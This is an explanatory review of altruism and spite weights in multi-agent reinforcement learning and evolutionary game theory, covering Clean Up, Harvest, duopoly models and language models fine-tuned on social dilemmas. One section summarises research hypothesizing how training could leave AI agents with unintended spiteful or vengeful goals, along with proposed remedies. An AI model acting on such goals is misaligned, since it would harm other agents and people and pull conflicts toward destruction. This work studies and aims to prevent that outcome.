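The self-interest level, s*, is the largest share of their own reward that agents can keep while cooperation remains every agent's best choice. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, s* is 3/4. This is equivalent to a β of 1/3, the threshold already calculated for that game.

The self-interest level can fall as a group grows while β stays the same. Suppose that cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the others 3 in total, however many they are. β is then 1/3 for every group size, because the cost and the total benefit do not change. The self-interest level is 3/4 for two players, 3/5 for three and 1/3 for seven, which can give the false impression that larger groups need much more altruism.

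*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) derives the same rule from biology. Each agent's reward is its own payoff plus the other agents' payoffs, each multiplied by the pair's genetic similarity, h. Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma is then worthwhile only if the payoff an agent gives up is less than h times what the other player gains.

The table converts the common settings to a weight on the sum of the others' payoffs.

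| Setting | β |
|---|---|
| Share s of own payoff kept, the rest divided among n − 1 others | (1 − s) / ((n − 1)s) |
| Weight α on own payoff and 1 − α on the other's, two players | (1 − α) / α |
| Weight m on the average of the others' payoffs | m / (n − 1) |
| cos φ × own payoff + sin φ × others' average | tan φ / (n − 1) |
| Genetic similarity h | h |
| Reward ρ for scoring in Pong, if only a miss changes the payoff | −ρ |

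Some designs have no single equivalent weight. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) puts the α from the second row into a nonlinear formula like Andreoni and Miller's, so the weight on another agent's payoff falls as that agent gets richer. In Clean Up and Harvest, agents with this design earned a higher total payoff than selfish or inequity-averse agents and shared it more equally.

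Willis and colleagues present reward exchange as a binding contract between selfish agents, not as altruism. An agent under such a contract tries only to maximise the points it ends up with, but it makes the same choices as an altruist with the corresponding β, so an observer who sees only the game's payoffs can't tell the two apart.

### How much weight two games require

In simple games, s* can be calculated from the payoffs. For games too complex to solve, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) estimated s* by training agents, in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. Each agent had its own network and at first learned only from its own payoff, while the researchers added players one at a time. In Commons Harvest, another version of Harvest, groups of two to four managed the apples well, but groups of five to seven ate them all, so none could regrow.

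The researchers then lowered s step by step and trained the groups of seven for 9,000 episodes at each value. Starting with selfish agents makes this a demanding test, because agents that already cooperate might continue to do so at a weight on others' payoffs too low to make selfish agents start.

To estimate s*, they averaged the total payoff over five training runs at each value of s. They then used Dunnett's test, which compares several averages with one reference, to see which values did significantly worse than the one with the highest average. Their estimate of s* is the largest value of s that did not do significantly worse. The table shows the averages near this threshold.

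| β | Share kept (s) | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.46 | 208 | |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.40 | 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.60 | 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.75 | 0.18 | | 4,313 |

For Commons Harvest, s* is between 0.29 and 0.33, so full cooperation needs a β between about 0.33 and 0.4. For Clean Up, s* is between 0.25 and 0.29, which corresponds to a β between about 0.4 and 0.5.

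In Commons Harvest, the total nearly doubled when β rose from 0.33 to 0.4. The five runs at 0.33 differed widely, which suggests that agents had begun to cooperate in some runs but not in others. In Clean Up, the total rose more gradually, and agents already earned 79 per cent of the best total at 0.33.

The difference between the two thresholds is uncertain. Willis and colleagues treated a result as significantly worse if its p-value was below 0.1, and the p-value for Clean Up at a β of 0.4 was 0.06. With the more common cut-off of 0.05, the threshold for Clean Up would also be between 0.33 and 0.4. The agents had also trained for longer by the time they reached the higher weights, which may account for some of the improvement.

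The threshold also depends on the agents' earlier training. A second set of runs started with agents that had only played alone and so had no habit of competing for apples. These agents learned to cooperate even with a weight slightly below the estimated range, although more slowly.

### A game in which exchange did not help

The third game, Externality Mushrooms, has five agents and mushrooms of several colours. A red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it, a green one gives 2 points divided among all five agents, and a blue one gives 3 points divided among the other four. Judging by these immediate payoffs, an agent should eat red mushrooms if its β is below 1/3 and blue ones if its β is above 1/3.

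However, reward exchange slightly lowered the total payoff. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green mushrooms will later benefit when others eat them. Even a selfish agent therefore does better in the long run by choosing green over red. Agents learned this if they trained alone first and then in growing groups, because a green mushroom is worth more to the eater when fewer agents share it. Agents that trained in a group of five from the start ate almost only red mushrooms and earned less.

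An observer who looked only at immediate payoffs would misread the successful agents. Choosing green over red would imply a weight β of at least 0.375, even though the agents learned only from their own payoffs. Choosing green over blue would imply a β of at most 0.29, so no single weight could explain an agent that preferred green to both red and blue.

### Comparison with Levine's altruists

The thresholds for Commons Harvest and Clean Up are above 0.29, Levine's estimate of the disposition of altruistic people, and far above 0.13, the weight his altruists put on a stranger's payoff. The thresholds are comparable with Levine's numbers because both apply to the sum of the others' payoffs and each game treats all its agents alike. The results suggest that seven agents with the weight of Levine's altruists, trained in the same way, would fall well short of the best total in Commons Harvest.

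The thresholds don't show that seven such people would fail, because they describe how a particular learning algorithm moves away from defection, while people can foresee that the apples will run out and agree on who should clean. Levine also seems to have underestimated kindness towards strangers. The strongly altruistic students in the study by Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk had a weight above both thresholds when they were ahead, but below both when they were behind. An agent that cleans the river while others eat soon falls behind, so even these students might stop cleaning.

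*Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (2026) sets the size of a built-in weight from human data. The researchers measured how much worse people felt when their choices harmed a partner, converted this into a single guilt weight and trained agents with it in a matching lottery game. The agents made the safe choice 45.9 per cent of the time, compared with 48.4 per cent for people. Agents with no guilt or a fixed penalty matched people less closely. But the weight came from the same kind of choice the agents faced, so the match doesn't show that the weight would reproduce human behaviour in a game like Clean Up.

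### Agents that cannot see others' rewards

Hughes, McKee, Willis and their colleagues all trained agents whose reward included the other agents' payoffs. Outside a simulation, an agent can usually see what others do but not how much they gain. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained agents without access to the others' payoffs. Each agent learned to predict its own payoff from its observations and actions. It then used what it had learned to estimate what it would have earned in the other agents' place, based on their observations and actions, which it could still see during training.

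The researchers either added the estimates to the reward or used them to adjust how strongly each action was reinforced. The table shows the group's total payoff and the poorest agent's payoff, averaged over eight training runs. The altruists gained when the others' average payoff rose.

| Agents | Clean Up: total | Clean Up: poorest | Commons Harvest: total | Commons Harvest: poorest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
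| Selfish | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Altruistic, true payoffs | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 1 |
| Altruistic, estimates adjusting the learning | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 9 |
| Inequity-averse, true payoffs | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity-averse, estimates in the reward | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0 |

The estimates were good enough to produce cooperation in both games, although in Commons Harvest the altruists earned more in total when they knew the true payoffs.

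In Clean Up, the inequity-averse agents did better with estimates of other agents' payoffs than with the true payoffs. An agent that has just eaten looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though the cleaner will soon have apples too. When agents had the true payoffs and a strong dislike of being ahead, they stopped eating altogether. The version with estimates also counted what each agent could expect to earn later, which made the cleaners look less poor. The advantage in the table comes from counting these future earnings, which roughly doubled the total payoff. Without that, the estimates would have done worse than the true payoffs.

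Adding a social term to an agent's reward often changes the reward's scale as well, so some of the benefit may have nothing to do with the other agents. In a control experiment in Commons Harvest, Mohamed and colleagues rescaled agents' own rewards without giving any weight to others' payoffs. These agents earned 302 in total, compared with 211 for ordinary selfish agents, and the poorest of them earned 31.

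Estimates of this kind also change the scale of the weight. In one test, two of the five agents in Clean Up valued an apple at 2 points instead of 1. An agent that values its own apples at 1 would count each of their apples as only 1 point, so its effective weight on their payoffs is half what its designers set. Total payoffs were still similar to those of agents that knew the true values.

### Why more altruism is not smoothly more cooperation

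Under a linear weight, an agent's best action changes only when β crosses a threshold, which sometimes depends on what the other agents are doing. Mohamed and colleagues also used the game Escape Room, in which a door opens only if at least three of five agents pull a lever in the same step. An agent loses 1 point for pulling, and each agent at the open door gets 10. If two agents are pulling and two are waiting at the door, any β above 0.05 makes it worthwhile for the fifth to pull. If nobody else is pulling, no weight makes it worthwhile. Altruistic agents can therefore remain stuck until enough of them happen to pull in the same step.

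Guo and colleagues found that the amount of reward sharing needed in a harvesting game depended on the map. Partial reward exchange was enough on two maps, but an open map required a fully common reward because restraint was harder there.

A weight also doesn't determine which player should do what. In their earlier paper, Willis and colleagues describe a three-player game, Too Many Cooks in Prison, in which the total payoff is highest when exactly two players cooperate. With a β of 1/3, each of the three ways to arrange this is an equilibrium. But all the players have the same incentives, so they can't work out from their rewards which one should defect.

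A larger weight also makes it harder for agents to learn which of their own actions earned a reward, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem. If the payoffs of seven agents fluctuate independently and by similar amounts, an agent's reward fluctuates 1.4 times as much as its own payoff at a β of 0.4, and 2.6 times as much at a β of 1. These larger fluctuations make the effect of any single action harder to detect. This may be why, in the second set of runs by Willis and colleagues, agents that kept the share s* earned a higher group total than agents trained on that total directly.

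Sharing rewards can also produce lazy agents, which benefit from the others' work without contributing. When β is 1, an agent's reward is the same whoever eats an apple, so the reward does nothing to correct an unequal division of labour. Among the altruists that knew the true payoffs in Clean Up, the two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning, while the richest ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing. An observer who fitted a weight to each agent separately would probably conclude that the cleaners were altruists and the richest agent was selfish, although they all had the same reward formula.

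## When caring about or harming rivals earns an agent more

Designers wrote a weight into the rewards of the agents in Clean Up and Harvest. An agent could also acquire a weight that nobody intended, if agents with that weight tend to outcompete agents without it. Biologists and economists have studied when this should happen, mostly for animals, people and firms.

The argument starts from a population of players who put different weights β on one another's payoffs and pass these weights on to their copies or imitators. Players with higher payoffs leave more copies, whatever their utility, so a player gains nothing merely by wanting a rival to do badly. Selfish players have an advantage because they never give up payoff to help or harm anyone. Players with other weights may also survive if selection compares players with rivals they can harm, or if others behave differently because they know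 a player's weight.

### Selection by comparison with rivals

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, when everyone else uses it, a newcomer with a different strategy can't outscore them. In a very large population, one newcomer barely affects the average score, so it can succeed only by raising its own score. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) showed that in a small population a newcomer can also succeed by lowering everyone else's score.

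In a population of n agents, a newcomer spreads if its payoff is higher than the others' average. The most successful newcomer is therefore the one that maximises

own payoff − (sum of the others' payoffs) / (n − 1)

This is the linear formula with β = −1/(n − 1). With 2 agents, β is −1, and only the lead over the other agent counts. With 30 agents, β is −1/29, or about −0.034.

Even a weight of −0.034 is enough to make an agent attack if the attack takes far more from the target than from the attacker. Suppose a developer took a population of 30 agents from the games that McKee and colleagues used, where a shot takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target, and kept the agents that beat the others' average. A shot would lower the shooter's score by 1 and the others' average by 1.7, so the shooter would gain on that average. In populations of 51 or more, it would not.

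*Evolutionarily Stable Preferences in Contests* (Leininger, 2008) analyzes a contest in which two players spend money to win a prize worth V. Each player's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, and neither gets its money back. Two selfish players spend V/4 each and earn V/4 each on average. If one of them has a β of −1 and the other knows it, the spiteful player spends 4V/9 and the selfish one cuts back to 2V/9. The spiteful player then earns 2V/9 on average, and the selfish one earns V/9.

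The spiteful player earns less than it would by being selfish, but twice as much as its opponent. Whether it spreads depends on population size. If everyone else is selfish and pairs form at random, the spiteful player earns more than the others do on average only in a population of five or fewer.

Leininger shows that the stable weight in this contest is −1/(n − 1) for every population size. In a population of two, the players together spend the full value of the prize and earn nothing on average. In a population of 30, each earns 0.241V, close to the 0.25V that selfish players earn. Players end up spending the same amounts if selection acts directly on spending instead of weights, so this kind of spite does not require players to know each other's weights.

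Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, argues that a firm can outlast profit-maximising competitors by giving up some profit, if this lowers their profits by more than its own. The firm needs enough market power for its decisions to affect their profits.

Whether harming a rival gives an agent an advantage under selection depends largely on which rivals it is compared with. Ireland (2006), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, gives an example with two separate markets and two firms in each. A newcomer in one market loses 1 and makes its direct competitor lose 10, while the firms in the other market earn 2 each. The other three firms average −2, so the newcomer beats their average despite losing money. Ireland doubts that the two profitable firms would copy a failing one, so also considers a stricter rule under which only newcomers that at least break even can spread.

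A developer who kept only the top scorer would also reject that newcomer. But this kind of selection can still favour spite, because harming a rival makes that rival less likely to come first. Adding the same number to every score does not change the winner, so gaining a point helps an agent as much as every rival losing one. With 29 evenly matched rivals, one rival losing a point helps the agent 1/29 as much as gaining a point does, the same ratio as when agents are compared with the average.

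If the rivals are not evenly matched, the weight concentrates on the strongest. An agent with only one serious competitor has a β close to −1 towards that competitor and close to 0 towards everyone else. Winner-takes-all selection can therefore make an agent in a population of 30 as spiteful towards one rival as it would be in a two-player contest. Large attacks are worth less than the linear formula implies, because a 50-point hit can at most put one rival out of contention. That raises an evenly matched agent's chance of winning from 1 in 30 to 1 in 29.

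Population size no longer matters if each match decides which of its two players survives. *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation* (Morgan and Steiglitz, 2003) changes the standard model of selection so that local outcomes decide who reproduces, and finds that spite can then evolve. *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) notes that any symmetric two-player game becomes zero-sum when players care only about the difference between their payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both give a difference of 0, while a lone defector gets 5 more than the other player, so players who care only about the difference have no reason to cooperate.

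### Commitment in a duopoly

A non-zero weight can also raise a player's own payoff if other players know about it and react. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, trace this idea to Schelling's work on commitment. They separate the direct effect of a weight, which comes from the player's own change in behaviour, from the indirect effect, which comes from the other player's response.

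A market with two firms shows how this works. The firms produce quantities q1 and q2, have no costs, and sell everything at a price of A − q1 − q2. If firm 1 puts a weight of β on firm 2's profit, its utility is

(q1 + β × q2) × (A − q1 − q2)

and its best output is

q1 = [A − (1 + β) × q2] / 2

Two selfish firms each produce A/3 and earn A²/9. If firm 1 has a β of −1, q2 drops out of the formula, so firm 1 produces A/2 whatever its rival does. A selfish rival that knows this cuts its output to A/4, which makes the price A/4. Firm 1 then earns A²/8, more than the A²/9 it would earn as a selfish firm, and its rival earns A²/16.

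With a milder β of −0.1, firm 1 produces slightly more than a selfish firm would. If its rival did not react, this would reduce firm 1's profit by about 0.0005A². But the rival cuts its output, which raises the price and adds about 0.0038A² to firm 1's profit, more than offsetting the loss.

A weight of −1 is the best one to have against a selfish rival, but it can't be stable. If both firms have it, each produces A/2, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything. To find the stable weight, suppose the rival's weight is b. When firm 1 produces q1, the rival produces [A − (1 + b) × q1] / 2, and firm 1 earns

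q1 × [A − (1 − b) × q1] / 2

Firm 1's own profit is highest when q1 is A / [2(1 − b)]. If both firms have weight b, each produces A / (3 + b). A firm has no reason to change its weight when these two quantities are equal, which happens at b = −1/3.

Each firm then produces 3A/8 and earns 3A²/32, about 16 per cent less than it would if both firms were selfish. The table shows a firm's payoff, as a multiple of A², when both weights are known.

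| Firm's own weight | Selfish rival | Rival with −1/3 | Rival with −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.090 | 0.063 |
| −1/3 | 0.120 | 0.094 | 0.056 |
| −1 | 0.125 | 0.083 | 0 |

The firms face a social dilemma over their own weights. Both would be better off if both were selfish, but if only one became selfish, its payoff would fall from 0.094 to 0.090. Spite raises a firm's payoff only if its rival responds by producing less. A rival with a β of −1 never does, so selfishness is best against it.

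Traits other than spite can also work as commitments. Heifetz and colleagues show that selection can favour players who overestimate how much their own actions will earn. Applied to this duopoly, their method predicts that each firm will overestimate A by a fifth and produce 2A/5. An observer who assumed that the firms knew the true A would fit a β of −1/2 to both, although neither firm cares about the other's profit.

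### When commitment favours altruism

Spite earns a firm more in the duopoly because its rival produces less when it sees the firm produce more. In other games, players respond to more effort with more effort, so a player does best by committing to be friendly. Economists call actions strategic substitutes if more of one player's action makes it worthwhile for the other to do less, and strategic complements if it makes it worthwhile for the other to do more. Bester and Güth (1994) found in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?* that whether selection favours altruism or self-interest depends on this difference.

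DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, use a game from Bester and Güth's work that covers both cases:

payoff = own action × (m + k × other's action − own action)

Here m is a positive constant, and k describes how one player's action affects the other. In the duopoly, m is A and k is −1. Alex Possajennikov proved that the stable weight is k / (2 − k). This is −1/3 for the duopoly and positive whenever k is positive.

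Suppose two partners choose how much effort to put into a project, with m at 1 and k at 1/2. Two selfish partners each put in 0.667 and earn 0.444. The stable weight is 1/3, and two partners who have it each put in 0.75 and earn 0.469. Unlike the spiteful firms, both earn more than they would if both were selfish.

Heifetz and colleagues give a rule that predicts the sign of the trait selection favours in a wider class of two-player games. When the trait is a weight on the other player's payoff, the sign depends on whether the players' actions are complements or substitutes. Selection favours altruism if they are complements, even when the actions do harm. In an arms race, for example, one country's weapons make the other less safe and lead it to build more of its own. A country known to care about its neighbour's safety builds fewer weapons, its neighbour responds by building fewer too,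 and both gain.

The weight that the rule favours would survive once everyone had it. Under the model's conditions, a population that starts with every possible weight also converges on it, as long as types with higher payoffs grow faster. These conditions require a single equilibrium for each pair of weights, so they exclude Chicken, which has several.

An altruist can earn more than it would in a selfish pair and still earn less than its rivals. If only one partner has an altruism weight of 1/3, that partner earns 0.446, slightly more than the 0.444 each player earns in a selfish pair, but the selfish partner benefits from the extra effort and earns 0.465. In a large population, the altruist still earns more than the average selfish player, because most selfish players meet each other. In a population of 12 or fewer, it earns less than the others' average.

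### Whether rivals can see the weight

Committing to a weight helps an agent only if the other player responds to it. Suppose the selfish firm cannot see that its rival has a β of −1, and keeps producing A/3. The spiteful firm produces A/2 and earns A²/12, less than the A²/9 it would earn if selfish. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) proves that when players cannot observe each other's preferences, every stable outcome is a Nash equilibrium of the game's actual payoffs. In the duopoly, that means both firms behave selfishly.

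Visible weights also create an incentive to bluff. If a rival wrongly believes that a firm is spiteful and cuts its own output to A/4, the firm can produce 3A/8 instead of A/2 and earn 0.141A² instead of 0.125A². *Evolution of Preferences* leaves out such bluffing, but *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) lets the ability to deceive evolve together with preferences, because mimics can gain the benefits of a visible preference without the losses from acting on it.

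Spite might not last even when preferences are perfectly visible. Dekel and colleagues show that if preferences can take any form, not just a linear weight, stable outcomes must be efficient, meaning that no alternative would make one player better off without making another worse off. Two firms with weights of −1/3 are far from efficient. A newcomer could use a strategy economists call the secret handshake, producing 3A/8 against them, as they do, but only A/4 against its own kind. It would earn as much as they do when it met them, and more, A²/8, when it met another newcomer.

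DiGiovanni and colleagues answer that the secret handshake is a complicated strategy, and that an agent is at a disadvantage if it has to learn such a strategy, store it and work out when to use it. But weights have the same disadvantage, because a firm with a weight has to work out its best response to each rival, while a firm that always produces A/3 does not. If working out a response reduces a firm's payoff even slightly, the only stable strategy in a single game is to play the selfish equilibrium action every time.

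The result can change when agents play several games. An agent with fixed actions must then store a separate action for each game, while an agent with a weight can use the same number in all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations of ten agents that played two versions of the game above, with different values of k. When the penalty for each extra number an agent stored was large enough, populations settled on a single weight. They became mildly altruistic when games with k at 0.5 and −0.5 were equally common. When k was −0.75 in one game and 0.05 in the other, they became spiteful even if the first, strongly competitive game made up only about a tenth of play.

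These simulations show that one weight can replace many separate rules while using fewer stored numbers, but not that it usually does. The researchers set the penalty for each stored number just high enough for populations almost always to settle on a weight. That penalty was 100 to 200 times the penalty for working out a response, which they acknowledge may look unrealistically large. When the strongest effects in a game were weak, with k between −0.1 and 0.1, the evolved weight was about zero.

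### Four routes to spite in machine learning

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, apply this theory to AI. They worry that spiteful systems would be more willing to enter destructive conflicts, because a spiteful agent minds its own losses less if the other side loses too. They define spite as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions. This definition covers vengefulness and hostility to particular groups as well as a constant negative β. They hypothesize four ways that training might produce spite, which experiments on trained agents could test.

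**Commitment.** Training could favour a spiteful agent because others give way to it, as the selfish firm does in the duopoly. The closest real practice is training agents together in games such as Chicken, where a player who clearly won't back down can make the other back down. But the benefit of commitment comes from how the others later learn to respond, which ordinary learning updates leave out. Developers would include that benefit if they compared finished agents after the others had adapted. Because the other agents respond to what an agent does, a fixed habit of never backing down would work as well as a spiteful goal.

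**A proxy for reward.** An agent may learn to harm others because harming them reliably goes with a high score. Macé and colleagues give the example of selecting the highest scorer in a shared environment. Developers do something similar in population-based training, where they train many agents at once and periodically replace the weakest with altered copies of the strongest. Such selection can favor spite only if the agents can affect one another's scores, which they can't if each plays alone in its own copy of a game. The relative scoring in GRPO doesn't favor spite either, since one answer normally can't make another worse.

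Tournaments are a closer match. *Reinforcement Learning* describes a league in which each side of a two-player game has a main agent and three "exploiters", agents that train to find weaknesses in others. The researchers track the agents with Elo ratings, which depend only on who beats whom. In a mixed-motive game, selecting agents by such a rating would reward beating the opponent, regardless of how much the two players earned.

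Most competitive training, however, uses games that are already zero-sum. In a two-player zero-sum game, selfish and spiteful agents have the same best strategies, so spite earns an agent no more than selfishness does. Macé and colleagues think that training on many such games could push agents towards general spite, because reducing the opponent's reward is the same as increasing one's own. But that equivalence means only that training doesn't discourage spite. Whether an agent becomes spiteful depends on which goal its network learns more easily.

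Developers and users also select among successive versions of a product. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models an AI agent's versions as a lineage that grows when users reward its behaviour. The agents choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct, and selection favours long-run growth. Because that growth depends on rewards from users, a version gains from harming a competitor only if the harm brings it more of those rewards.

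**Imitation of people.** Developers train language models on human writing and often adjust them using people's ratings. If people retaliate even when it does them no good, a model that predicts or pleases them well may learn to do the same. Macé and colleagues add that negotiators often wrongly assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss, which could make the training examples more hostile than the situation requires. This explanation closely fits how models are trained, but the examples also contain a great deal of generosity. In the experiments with people, unprovoked harm was usually uncommon and anger at unfair treatment was widespread, so an accurate imitator should be vengeful more often than generally spiteful. It may also only reproduce what a person would do in a given scene, without having a goal to cause harm.

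**Faulty generalisation.** An agent may learn a reasonable response to other agents and apply it too widely or too harshly. Suppose two agents cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma because each would defect forever after a single betrayal. If neither betrays the other in training, neither punishes, so an agent that would punish forever earns as much as one that would stop after three rounds. Training therefore doesn't correct the harsher policy.

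Any training on a limited set of situations leaves gaps like this, so the match with practice is broad but not very informative. With the same gap, training would also fail to correct an agent that forgives too easily. Macé and colleagues support the harsher possibility with evidence that people take revenge even on strangers they will never meet again, and that they match punishment to the offence more than to what would deter another. They also suggest that a simple wish to punish may be easier to learn than how to calculate when punishment is useful.

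### Proposed remedies

Macé and colleagues suggest that developers could select interacting agents by absolute score instead of rank. Developers could also reward agents for benefiting others, or search for situations that provoke conflict and then penalise spiteful behaviour in them. In the training data, they could replace zero-sum games with other tasks that teach the same skills, remove games whose actions are strategic substitutes, and filter out spiteful examples or instruct the people who provide examples to avoid them.

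Each remedy addresses only some of the routes. Selecting agents by absolute score removes the advantage of harming rivals to get ahead of them, but the weight of −1/3 in the duopoly arises even under absolute scores. Removing games with strategic substitutes would address that case but not the effects of selecting by rank. Neither change would affect what a model learns from people.

A group of altruists can sometimes earn less in total than a selfish group, but *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (2012) shows that in symmetric games this happens only at unstable equilibria. At stable ones, more altruism either raises the total or leaves it unchanged. The result does not cover agents that are still learning, for which a large weight on others' rewards can make it harder to tell which actions earned a reward.

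A less spiteful agent may also get worse deals. In the duopoly, if one of two firms with weights of −1/3 becomes selfish, its payoff falls from 0.094A² to 0.090A² and its rival's rises to 0.120A². Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small for AI systems, because other agents may not know that developers have made a system less spiteful, or may already have committed to a course of action. If they are right, spite is also less useful as a commitment, and training is less likely to produce it for that reason.

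They propose these remedies mainly for systems that did not end up with the goals their developers intended, and they are not confident the remedies would work there. If a system's final goals grow out of tendencies it picked up early in training, developers would have to predict which of those tendencies will last. They would also need a test that separates spite from useful punishment. An agent that never accepted a loss to punish others could not deter them from cheating it, and a single punishment of this kind looks the same whether the agent wants to deter cheating or to see the cheat suffer.

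## Whether agents carry altruism or spite from training into new games

In theory, training could give an agent a weight on other players' payoffs that nobody intended, but only tests on trained agents can show whether this happens. These tests must use new games, because a weight and a habit can lead to the same choices in the training game. Trained agents do carry favourite moves, simple rules and ways of reasoning into new games. There is much less evidence that they carry over a weight on other players' payoffs.

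### What would count as an acquired weight

An agent has acquired an altruism or spite weight only if it gives up some of its own payoff because of what others stand to gain or lose, and does so in games whose payoffs differ from those it trained on.

Suppose an agent is trained in a game where pressing a button takes 1 point from it and gives its partner 3. An experimenter then swaps the two numbers, so pressing takes 3 points from the agent and gives its partner 1. An agent with a β of 1/2 presses the button only in the first game, while an agent with a habit of pressing does so in both.

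The experimenter has to vary the effect on the partner as well as the agent's own loss. An agent that ignores its partner and presses whenever its own loss is small would pass a test that varied only that loss. With the agent's loss held at 1 point, the agent with a β of 1/2 should stop pressing if the partner gains only half a point. If the partner instead loses 3 points, only an agent with a β below −1/3 should press.

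Neural networks may not learn to represent other agents' interests. Macé and colleagues say they would reconsider their work on spite if networks trained at length in mixed-motive games learned nothing that depends on whether others get what they want.

### Aggression, selection and unfamiliar partners

In an early experiment, Leibo and colleagues put two agents in Gathering, a game in which each apple is worth 1 point and regrows after a delay. Agents can also fire a beam, which earns no points directly but temporarily removes any agent it hits twice. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired most when apples were scarce and removal lasted a long time.

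Removing a rival leaves more apples for the shooter, so a β of zero explains both the firing and its link with scarcity, even though the beam alone might make these agents look spiteful. A β of zero also explains the cooperation in a second game, Wolfpack, where two wolves both earn a reward if they are close together when one catches the prey. The wolves hunted together more when this shared reward was larger, as selfish wolves would.

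Leibo and colleagues also matched agents trained with plentiful apples against agents trained with scarce ones. The payoffs formed a prisoner's dilemma, so the two kinds of agent must have kept different habits when they met. An experimenter could test for spite by moving the aggressive agents to a map with more apples than they can collect and deducting reward for every shot. Even there, an agent that kept firing might only be repeating what worked in training, unless it fired less when a hit did less harm.

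*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) used evolutionary selection to set how much agents cared about one another. A population of 50 agents played Clean Up or Harvest in groups of five. Each agent's reward was its own payoff plus the output of a small neural network that took as input the recent or expected payoffs of everyone in the group. The agents learned from this combined reward, while a slower evolutionary process copied and mutated the small networks.

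The researchers compared several forms of selection. In one, each agent had its own reward network, which spread if that agent earned a high payoff, and groups formed at random. Evolutionary theory predicts this will not produce altruism. This selection also did little to favor spite, because in a population of 50 a shot lowered the others' average payoff by barely more than it lowered the shooter's own.

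Another version grouped cooperative agents together, so that altruists mostly benefited other altruists. In a third, all five players in a game used the same reward network, which spread if the group's total payoff was high. Wang and colleagues report that the third version resolved such dilemmas without a hand-written formula for the agents' social preferences.

Selection can therefore produce a useful regard for others that no designer specified. But it favoured networks that raised the group's total reward, which amounts to selecting with a β of 1. The evolved weights also differed between Clean Up and Harvest, so each set may work only in the game where it evolved. A direct test would be to give a network that evolved in Clean Up to new agents learning Harvest.

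An extra reward can also lead agents to cooperate without leaving them with much regard for others. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) trained agents with an added motive to protect their reputation. By the end of training, this motive contributed very little to their total reward. Its main effect came earlier, when it helped the population discover that cleaning was worthwhile. The paper concludes that the motive is not a "pure taste for altruism".

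DeepMind's Melting Pot suite, which includes Clean Up, tests agents with partners they did not meet in training. Some of the agents trained on their own payoffs and others on the group's shared reward. The tests show whether an agent's behaviour survives a change of partners, but each agent still plays the game it trained on. An agent that keeps cleaning the river in Clean Up with new partners may care about their payoffs, or it may only have learned to clean the river.

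### Language models trained on one dilemma

Language models are easier to test for an altruism or spite weight, because they can read a new payoff table without further training. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) trained a small model, Gemma2-2b, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The model's main opponent played tit for tat, which copies the other player's previous move. The prompt called the two moves "action1" and "action2" and did not mention cooperation.

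One copy of the model was rewarded for its own points, and another for the two players' total. A third received a reward of -3 whenever it defected against an opponent that had just cooperated, and 0 otherwise.

Training on the players' total points gives the other player's points a weight (β) of 1, but the model could not have learned that weight from this game. With these payoffs, cooperating is always best at any weight above 1/3, so a model with a β of 0.4, a model with a β of 1 and a model that always chose "action1" would all have earned the same reward.

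Rewarding the model for its own points didn't make it good at earning them. It learned to defect. Against tit for tat, constant defection earns 1 point a round after the first round, while steady cooperation earns 3. The training probably credited each choice only with the points it earned immediately.

Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other games, with the moves renamed "action3" and "action4". The model trained on the total cooperated almost every time, whatever the payoffs and whatever its opponent had just done. It kept cooperating even in a game where players had to defect to get the highest total. A model that had learned to value the total would have defected in that game.

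Other tests also suggest a habit. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the original labels, the models could not adjust properly. When they gave the models unrelated prompts with the same labels and no payoffs, the models' choices often followed much the same pattern as before. The new labels do not rule out a habit based on numbering, because cooperation was still the lower-numbered move.

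The model trained to avoid betraying cooperators transferred better. In all the games, it almost never defected against an opponent that had just cooperated, and it mostly defected against one that had just defected. This rule is more sophisticated than always choosing the same move, but it depends only on the opponent's last move, not on what either player will gain or lose.

### Training on many payoff tables

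A model trained on hundreds of payoff tables is less likely to succeed by repeating one move. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two copies of GPT-4o on 400 worked examples each in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. Each example gave a prisoner's dilemma with different payoffs, in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing, and the reasoning that led to the best choice.

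In one set of examples, the best choice maximised the player's own expected payoff. The other set used a "moral" formula, which gave half the weight to that payoff and half to what the player would earn if the other player adopted the same strategy. The moral formula does not include the other player's payoff, so it is not an altruism weight, although the two often lead to the same action.

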